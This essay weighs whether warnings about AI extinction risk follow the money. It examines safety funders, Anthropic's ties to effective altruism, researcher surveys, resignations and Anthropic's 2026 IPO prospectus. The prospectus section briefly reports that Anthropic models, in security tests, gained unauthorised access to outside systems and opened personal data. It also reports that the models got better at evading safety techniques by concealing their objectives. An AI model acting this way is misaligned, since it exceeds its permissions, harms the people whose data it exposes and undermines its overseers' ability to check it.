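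The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected to its evidence. To support the claim that universities pay people to attack AI, Andreessen linked to a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and who, according to Jacobs, had found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Andreessen conceded that it isn't enough to identify people and impugn their motives. He then argued that AI has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster does, and that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis. But he later returned to motives, saying that safety experts are "paid to be doomers".

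### Where the money comes from

A few donors supply most of the money for AI safety work outside the AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, and it spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health, over 50% more than in 2024. A rough tally of AI safety funders from mid-2026, based on public information and a good deal of guesswork, puts the AI safety part at about $400 million, more than two-thirds of all the giving listed in the tally for 2025.

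| Funder | Main source of its money | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
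| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Donors have different incentives from the people they pay. Moskovitz and Tuna don't get richer by worrying about AI, and they could spend the money on malaria instead. Global health has received the largest share of their giving, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. But a grantee's salary depends on the donor's continued worry. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives Redwood as an example of a grantee that its staff encouraged to propose bigger plans.

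Advocates can reply that cancer researchers also depend on grants from people who fear cancer, and nobody thinks less of oncology for it. That is fair, but death records show how many people cancer kills, and there is no comparable record for superhuman AI. Funders must therefore rely more on their own judgement about which AI researchers are sensible, and a funder who is already worried may find worried researchers more sensible.

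Concentrated funding may also discourage dissent. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher who works on AI and biosecurity complained that effective altruists had led much of the city to treat extinction-level risks as likely or inevitable, often with little evidence. (Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) The researcher spoke anonymously "to avoid losing funding". One complaint doesn't prove that any funder would have punished the researcher, but fear of losing funding could still keep some people quiet.

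### Weiss-Blatt on the movement's donors and recruits

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, has tried to add up the funding for work on existential risk from AI. In a post saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she began with two summaries of that funding, one of $500 million and the other of $883 million. To each she added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the same risk, and arrived at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. If the tally's forecast is right, Coefficient alone will spend nearly $1.1 billion on AI safety in 2026.

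Weiss-Blatt's larger charge, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, is that effective altruists misled their own donors and recruits. She says they talked in public about bed nets against malaria, while their leaders regarded preventing extinction from AI as the real cause and hoped to win newcomers over to it. She quotes a good deal of frank discussion between members. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered to him only because they raised visibility and eventually drew more people into "the actual plot". Jonas Vollmer, who has helped allocate the movement's money, said in 2018 that his group prioritised the long-term future but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

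These quotations support the charge that members misled newcomers, although some of the people she quotes were objecting to the practice, and a 2019 guide advised members to mention a range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked. But the quotations are poor evidence that alarm was profitable. Members kept quiet about AI because they expected the subject to put people off, and if they had mainly wanted donations, they could have kept talking about malaria.

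Safety advocates' incentives changed in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a very rich funder, made AI safety a priority. A young researcher can now build a career in the field. Weiss-Blatt cites a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who observes that AI safety donations often support the movement's own members, including students at elite universities, whereas donations for bed nets go to some of the poorest people in the world.

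### Ties to Anthropic

Several of the people who built this funding network are close to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Dario Amodei and his colleagues Jack Clark and Amanda Askell have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

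Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The transfer answers the suspicion that they want to enrich themselves, but the causes they support still have a conflict of interest because they will have more money if Anthropic's share price rises.

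Forbes India put the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. Ten months later Bass (2026), in a post calling for a congressional investigation, put it at more than $7.7 billion and claimed that it made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The second figure is about fifteen times the first. Anthropic's valuation rose only about fourfold between February 2026, when Transformer gave it as $380 billion, and the share sale in November, so either the earlier estimate was far too low or Bass's is too high.

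Bass argues that METR and other groups that depend on this money need Anthropic to survive, and that the same money pays for articles about doom that make Anthropic's models look powerful. But a group that wants Anthropic's shares to rise has a reason to be lenient towards the company, and a warning that persuaded governments to halt AI development would wipe out much of the shares' value. Bass therefore has to assume that alarm raises the share price. Without that assumption, these financial ties are a better reason to expect lenience than exaggeration of the danger.

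Much more money may be coming. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is more than 25 times the roughly $4 billion Moskovitz and Tuna had given away by late 2025. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

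It isn't clear how much of this money will go to AI safety. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope to receive it. But a safety group that plans to ask Anthropic's staff for donations next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them now.

### Taylor's argument from inside the community

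Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a more careful version of the charge in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). "Timelines" are forecasts of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Taylor argued that social pressures push these forecasts towards early dates.

Taylor argues that project leaders who want a large sum have to claim that their project is worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon. Her precedent is the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, but it never produced the simulation.

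Fear of a rival has a similar effect. In 1982 Japan began Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a programme to create AI. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started a large programme of its own. By 1992 the Japanese effort was fizzling out, and The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to win government support. Taylor had heard similar reasoning in conversations about AI risk, where people said they had to develop AGI first because others would not make it safe.

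In Taylor's account, forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also escape criticism because some organisations keep their reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Outsiders then have nothing to rebut. Critics also face social penalties. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, AI researchers at MIT, where he taught, "dared not be seen having lunch with me", as he recalled. In 2018, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind today's AI, the researcher Yann LeCun replied that he and others had long said the same and were trying to do something about it. Taylor thought that a rule against criticising without offering a solution would silence most doubts about such forecasts.

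Despite the title, she thought people were mostly deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. She also expected the objection that people should just examine the technical arguments. She answered that nobody can do this in isolation, because readers, especially those with no expertise in AI, rely on others to decide which papers reach them and whether those papers are accurate.

Readers disputed much of this. One complained that the word "scam" accuses people of fraud, while the essay describes unconscious bias. Another argued that AI researchers had a reason to prefer late dates, because those who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared that more hype would damage the field's credibility. A third thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. She disagreed, but accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinion,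 including later dates, and that a full account would include it.

AI has advanced quickly since then. Six years later, one participant in the discussion returned to admit having been "way too bearish" about its practical impact, and wrote that the boosters of 2019 had been right that AI was underrated, "whatever their incentives". This doesn't refute Taylor, who never claimed to know that AGI was far off. The pressures could have worked as she described even if forecasts of early AGI were closer to the truth than forecasts of late AGI.

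Some advocates also say that their case doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argues that a pause is justified whether AGI is near or far. A campaigner who believes this has less reason to exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive, although donors will presumably still give more readily to prevent a disaster that seems close.

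### The stakes of people who say AI is safe or ordinary

Jensen Huang's shares in Nvidia are worth more than 100 times what Coefficient directed to all its causes in 2025. Soares wants restrictions on advanced chips, which would directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies, and earns more if they face few rules. Disconnect notes that the firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI, and mocks him for warning readers about everyone's motives but his own. His essay ranks AI with electricity and microchips and "probably beyond those", so he accepts the novelty claim about AI's benefits but rejects the one about its dangers, a combination that suits an investor in AI companies.

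a16z, as the firm calls itself, has since used the bootlegger argument to justify its own political programme, which it says it built to "stand up for builders" against groups that protect established companies. It has also helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. By Andreessen's definition, a bootlegger profits from a restriction. His firm profits from the absence of one, which gives it just as strong a motive to argue.

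Companies that release their models freely are in a similar position, because a licensing law could make their business impossible. Ng, whose students benefit from free models, describes himself in The Batch as "strongly pro open source" and encourages others to be equally open about their motives.

LeCun dismisses fears of an AI takeover and doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He has left Meta and founded a company to develop an alternative, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models. But he also needs them to believe that some other kind of AI will be far more capable, and persuading them that AI in general is ordinary would hurt his company.

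### Whether anyone is disinterested

If applied evenly, the charge applies to almost every well-informed speaker. Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter whose readers expect to hear that fear of AI is a panic. Government testers could expect smaller budgets if the models they test proved harmless. Retired scientists and researchers who have given up their shares have less at stake, but most of them have taken public positions and would be embarrassed to be wrong.

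These stakes are unequal, and the sums involved are a poor guide to how strongly they influence people. Huang could lose $1 billion with little effect on his life, whereas a researcher with a single funder could lose a job. Stakes can also conflict, sometimes within one organisation. A nonprofit that depends on grants from worried donors and hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to stress the danger of AI and a reason to avoid criticising one of the companies building it. A critic who dismisses Redwood's research because of its grant should also dismiss Andreessen's essay because of his investments, and would then be no closer to knowing whether AI is dangerous.

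## The reply that the warnings do not follow the money

Defenders of the warnings about AI argue that money does not explain them. They say that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same warnings before they had companies. They add that telling the public your product might kill everyone would be a foolish way to impress investors, shape the rules or distract from present harms.

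### Researchers outside the companies

The main evidence about outsiders comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied, or about 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

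The best-known question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round, is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, twice the median of 2023. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Just over half of those researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter at 25% or more. These estimates cover a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

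Company marketing is a poor explanation for these answers. Most respondents are academics, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. The respondents don't look like a lobby either. While 72% wanted more research on AI safety, 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

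But the defenders claim that outsiders worry *just as much* as insiders, which they can only show by comparing the two groups. Portfolio gives no separate figures for academics and company staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, come closer to a comparison. They interviewed 25 leading researchers from academia and companies in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews can't settle the matter, and a researcher can doubt explosive growth without doubting the danger. The critics would predict a difference in this direction, but we would also expect it if company researchers simply see the newest models first.

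A response rate of 10% is a more serious problem for the survey, because people who fear AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Self-selection can change the results a great deal. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a very similar question to their audience, the average answer was 50.5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes checks for participation bias in the 2023 round. Such checks can compare those who replied with those who didn't only on known characteristics, which don't include how much they fear AI. Even so, about 760 researchers with papers at leading venues gave a figure of 10% or more, and that would still be true even if everyone who ignored the email thought the danger was zero.

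AI Impacts is also an interested party. Its head, Katja Grace, used to work at MIRI and co-founded AI Impacts because she thought AI risk might be the most important thing to work on. Someone with that background might unintentionally word a question so that it produced high answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents in 2023 received four versions of the question, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is a good answer on extinction, but wording mattered much more elsewhere in the survey. Respondents in 2024 thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

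Researchers also disagree more than the average suggests. A quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found similar disagreement when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

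Results also depend on what a poll counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a severe cyberattack could cause that without threatening anyone's survival. In a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

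Critics who accept all these figures can still argue that academics who read the same news as everyone else may have got their fear from the companies. Vinsel's original complaint was that outsiders absorb the promoters' story and repeat it. To test that, we need to know what people thought before the companies were famous.

### Warnings older than the companies

Grace wrote *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a history of her own involvement, to answer people who had told her it was. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky for a better account of why he thought AI was so dangerous. The next year she stayed with the group of about twenty people around him in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and spent much of her time arguing with them. DeepMind, now part of Google, was founded later, in 2010, followed by OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

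AI Impacts ran its first survey of AI researchers in 2016, when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI. The median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in 2023, after the industry had grown enormously. If the fear came from investment or the companies' publicity, it should have grown over those seven years. The median did double by the end of 2024, but AI models had also become much more capable by then, so the rise is weak evidence about the influence of money.

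The companies' leaders also worried early. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who did not yet work in the technology industry, debated with Yudkowsky and others what to do about the danger from superintelligence. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the same piece, he called for governments to regulate it.

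This history refutes the claim that AI companies made up the danger to sell AI. Most critics make a weaker claim. One of Grace's readers agreed that nobody had invented the idea for that purpose, but could not rule out that companies were now using it that way. Another reader thought the subject convenient for a chief executive, because a warning can promote the product without sounding self-serving. A company can use a belief in its advertising just as easily when the belief is old and sincere.

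The same reader noticed that people who expect AI to be momentous are more likely to start AI companies. Of the people discussing superintelligence in 2013, we hear most from the few who now run companies worth a trillion dollars, and we would expect those few to have believed early. Their early warnings are therefore good evidence that they were sincere but very little evidence that they were right. They formed their beliefs before they had the money, but also before the current systems existed, so whatever convinced Amodei in 2013 was not anything Claude had done.

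Sincere people can still adjust what they say to suit their position. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely traced such a change in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* By November 2023, when OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, Altman was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and an essay he published the following September didn't mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published 14,000 words on how good a world with AI could be, partly because he disliked his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes the change to the pressure that investors, lawyers and regulators put on growing companies, although he allows that the two men may have changed their minds.

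If he is right about the pressure, the companies' interests pushed their leaders towards reassurance while they were raising money, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. In 2026 both men became gloomier again. The dates allow a critic to attribute this to Anthropic's approaching share sale, and a defender to attribute it to the attack on Hugging Face in July, which came before Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down.

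### Whether a company would choose to warn

Lovely also collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the American stock market since the release of ChatGPT. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helped such companies, their leaders should have been eager to join in. Elon Musk was the only current leader among them who had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped", Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, and Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple, asked on television about extinction, called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

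Lovely's most telling example comes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to stop talking about the danger. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm by pushing into AI. The meeting was private, so Zuckerberg had no audience to impress, and he treated warnings as bad for business.

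However, Facebook sold advertising and Apple sells phones. Such companies have little to gain from making AI look terrifying and much to lose from new rules. A company whose only important product is an advanced AI model is in a different position, because its investors have to believe that the model will change the world. Lovely himself reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to extinction. The companies closest to the technology were the ones that warned. We would expect this if warnings were good for that kind of business, but also if the companies' founders believed the warnings. Google DeepMind fits the first explanation less well, since it belongs to Google and does not have to raise money from outside investors.

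The argument that a plot would be foolish also depends on which plot the critic means. Telling customers that the product may kill them sounds foolish, but asking for rules that your company can easily satisfy does not. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column, observes that Amodei asked Congress to require outside audits but did not mention product liability. Audits would burden start-ups most, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic a lot. A company that wanted to protect its lead might well ask for audits and keep quiet about liability.

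Amodei's later proposals are harder to explain in this way. On November 30, 2026, he set out principles for AI legislation that would let the government block the release, or even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which reports both, replies that Anthropic's friends and beneficiaries would end up as the inspectors. That may be so, but Anthropic cannot choose who will run the government in five years, and a company that gives officials the power to stop its main product is taking a large risk that they will become unfriendly. The delay also puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if rivals keep training in the meantime, although only Anthropic knows whether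 the model would have been ready sooner.

Critics like Calo, who think that market forces reward sincere alarm, don't have to show that anyone made a plan at all.

### What Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Defenders of the warnings often point to people who lost something by speaking. The law has a rule for statements that harm the speaker. Courts usually refuse to hear what an absent person said elsewhere, because nobody can cross-examine that person. US federal courts make an exception if the statement was so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Damage to reputation does not count. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that harm the speaker, not the rest of the story told with them.

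According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google, mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Defenders of the warnings sometimes list him among the experts with no ties to a large AI company, which has been true only since he left. Leaving was probably a smaller sacrifice for him than for a young researcher, because he was in his mid-seventies and already famous. He also warned publicly that the technology he had spent his life on might destroy the world, which few scientists would enjoy doing. In return he became the most prominent scientist to warn about AI, and broadcasters now seek his opinion on subjects far from his research.

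Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his living and reputation now depend on the subject. But when he refused, few people knew his name and he couldn't count on finding an audience or donors, so a desire for money alone doesn't explain his decision.

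Jacob Coxon's case is more mixed. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he gave up a very well-paid career at 27. But Townhall says he had been at Anthropic for no more than four months, so most of what he lost there was presumably future pay, not shares he had already earned. It also says his post drew 165 million views and that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill within days to create a federal agency for AI. Few researchers have had that much influence. Townhall adds that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. This suggests he was already close to the safety movement, and may have been worried before he joined either company, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid him to resign.

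The legal rule helps show what these sacrifices prove. Courts developed it for facts that the speaker knows first-hand, such as an unpaid debt. Part of what Coxon said is of that kind. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and he added that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. He was in a position to hear them. His claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, so he can't know it first-hand. His resignation is equally good evidence that he believes both claims, but his belief is much better evidence that the first is true.

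Even the first rests on the word of one former employee who was arguing a case, though others support it in part. An employee at one of the companies, who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade admits that it found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews show that such people exist but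 not how common they are.

### Forecasters with less at stake

Superforecasters are people who have predicted events such as elections and wars with unusual accuracy. Most do not work in AI, and they gain standing from being right, not from being alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has asked them and AI specialists the same questions about AI, and in its studies the superforecasters think a catastrophe less likely. In a forecasting tournament the institute ran, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, the figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Both are well below the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, although that survey's question also covers a permanent loss of human power and has no deadline.

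This is the best evidence in the dispute that alarm increases with a person's stake. But stakes aren't the only difference between the groups. Specialists know more about AI, and people who find it frightening may be more likely to specialise in it. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers could later be checked, and nobody can be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction.

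Some of their forecasts about AI can now be checked, and the institute finds that recent progress has been faster than its panels expected. Its median expert also expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, according to Portfolio. So the people with less to gain have underestimated the speed of progress, and a reader who discounted the executives' forecasts because they own shares would have been further from the truth.

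Faster progress should raise the superforecasters' estimate of the danger if it was low because they expected AI to remain weak for decades. It matters less if they expected people to notice the danger and deal with it. One of Hanania's readers suspects that many optimistic forecasters assume governments will restrict the technology in time. If so, their low estimates partly assume that people will heed the warnings, and it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason to ignore the warnings.

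## Whether warnings of danger pay

Critics who call AI companies' warnings a form of marketing expect them to attract investors, lead to rules that hurt rivals, or distract from present harms. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is a good place to check whether warnings attract investors, because the company published long, detailed ones a few weeks before investors decided what to pay.

### What Anthropic told investors

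Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover "risk factors", meaning anything that could hurt investors. Many of these risks are ordinary, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or meeting local opposition to data centres. But Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

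L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another version of the warning, in which AI poses these risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". That condition suits Anthropic, which presents itself as the responsible developer. It benefits much less from the condition about autonomy, because autonomy is part of what it plans to sell. In a draft of the prospectus, described in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic looked forward to AI that would run for weeks with little or no human intervention.

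Anthropic also disclosed failures. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

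Critics who think warnings of danger help sell AI would not expect a company to publicise failures like these. Breaking into a computer system takes ability, but no customer wants a model that its maker is becoming less able to check. However, Anthropic was not free to leave its failures out.

### Why the law makes the warnings hard to interpret

Every company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue if the company left out a fact that a reasonable investor would have thought important, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. An unnecessary warning does a company little harm. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so investors are used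 to them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include any risk that might matter.

Managers who feared extinction, or who only wanted to impress investors, would have included the sentence about it. Managers who thought the idea absurd would probably have included it too, because their colleague Evan Hubinger had already given his estimate of more than 10% in public. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out that a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted him against a prospectus that played the danger down. Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". Since we would expect to read the sentence in all these cases, it is equally weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere and that it is selling something.

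The length of Anthropic's risk section is less informative than it first looks. SpaceX, which also has an AI business and sold shares under the same law in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250. Mills gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic's risk section, 50,400 for Quantinuum's and 15,600 for Meta's. But Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone considers a threat to civilisation, and its section is almost three-quarters as long as Anthropic's. Meta's figure may partly reflect what lawyers thought necessary in 2012, when the company went public as Facebook. Anthropic also had more ordinary risks to describe than most companies, including hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to buy computing power.

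Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He observes that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as everyday engineering. He also thinks it understated how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but said that slowing down would have to be an industry-wide decision. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

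Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor who reads that AI "could pose" existential risks can't tell whether Anthropic means one chance in six or one in a million. If Anthropic believed that investors pay more for a terrifying technology, it would probably have been more specific here. But its lawyers may have kept the wording vague because anyone who later sued the company could quote a definite number.

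Chakravorti reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A person harmed by one of its models could cite years of warnings to show that the company knew of the danger. Critics who regard the warnings as free publicity tend to overlook this legal risk.

The law left Anthropic more freedom in the founders' letter to shareholders, which is in the same document. The founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself" and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This is much closer to what the critics describe, since the founders present the danger as a consequence of the power. In the draft that reporters saw in September, Anthropic also wrote that "the market will reward" those who build "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential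 risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

The second passage suggests that warnings can pay even if nobody admires a dangerous product. Businesses that come to think of AI as risky may pay more to buy it from a careful supplier. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety. For this to work, customers must believe both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic's version is safer than the others, and the company's disclosures about its own models make the second harder to believe. Fear of one supplier's AI can also spread to the rest. Anthropic warned that a serious accident involving anyone's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

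### What investors did

The warnings did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. Anthropic priced them at $83 on November 18, above its target range of $70 to $78 (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*). Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* estimates that buyers asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. On the first day of trading, the price rose by as much as 34% before closing at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

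The increase from $78 to $83 shows that demand was stronger than the sellers had expected, but not whether the warnings frightened investors. Anthropic set its price range after it had published the prospectus, so the banks and the large investors they consulted already knew about the warnings. The range should therefore already have reflected any effect the warnings had on demand.

The range was also lower than earlier hopes. Financial Express says that Anthropic considered a valuation of around $2 trillion in early October and cut its target to around $1.5 trillion before it began presenting the shares to investors. Anyone who credits the warnings with the final $5 would have to explain why they did not prevent the $500 billion cut. Defenders of the warnings can't simply blame them for the cut either, because technology shares fell that autumn and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the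 third quarter.

Other things made the shares attractive. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate, reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. It had 11,900 customers each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Investors also had few ways to buy shares in a company that mainly develops advanced AI. Sam Altman, whose company hopes to sell shares in 2027, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

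WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* interprets the price as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI shares. This doesn't explain the first day of trading very well, because worries about AI pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows that day. Anthropic's shares rose anyway, so something about the company or the sale itself must have attracted buyers. It could have been revenue growth or a low offering price, since banks often sell new shares for somewhat less than buyers would pay. Isolating the effect of the warnings would require an otherwise identical Anthropic that had never given them. An experimenter could approximate that comparison by showing similar groups of investors the prospectus with and without the passage on existential risk and asking what they would pay.

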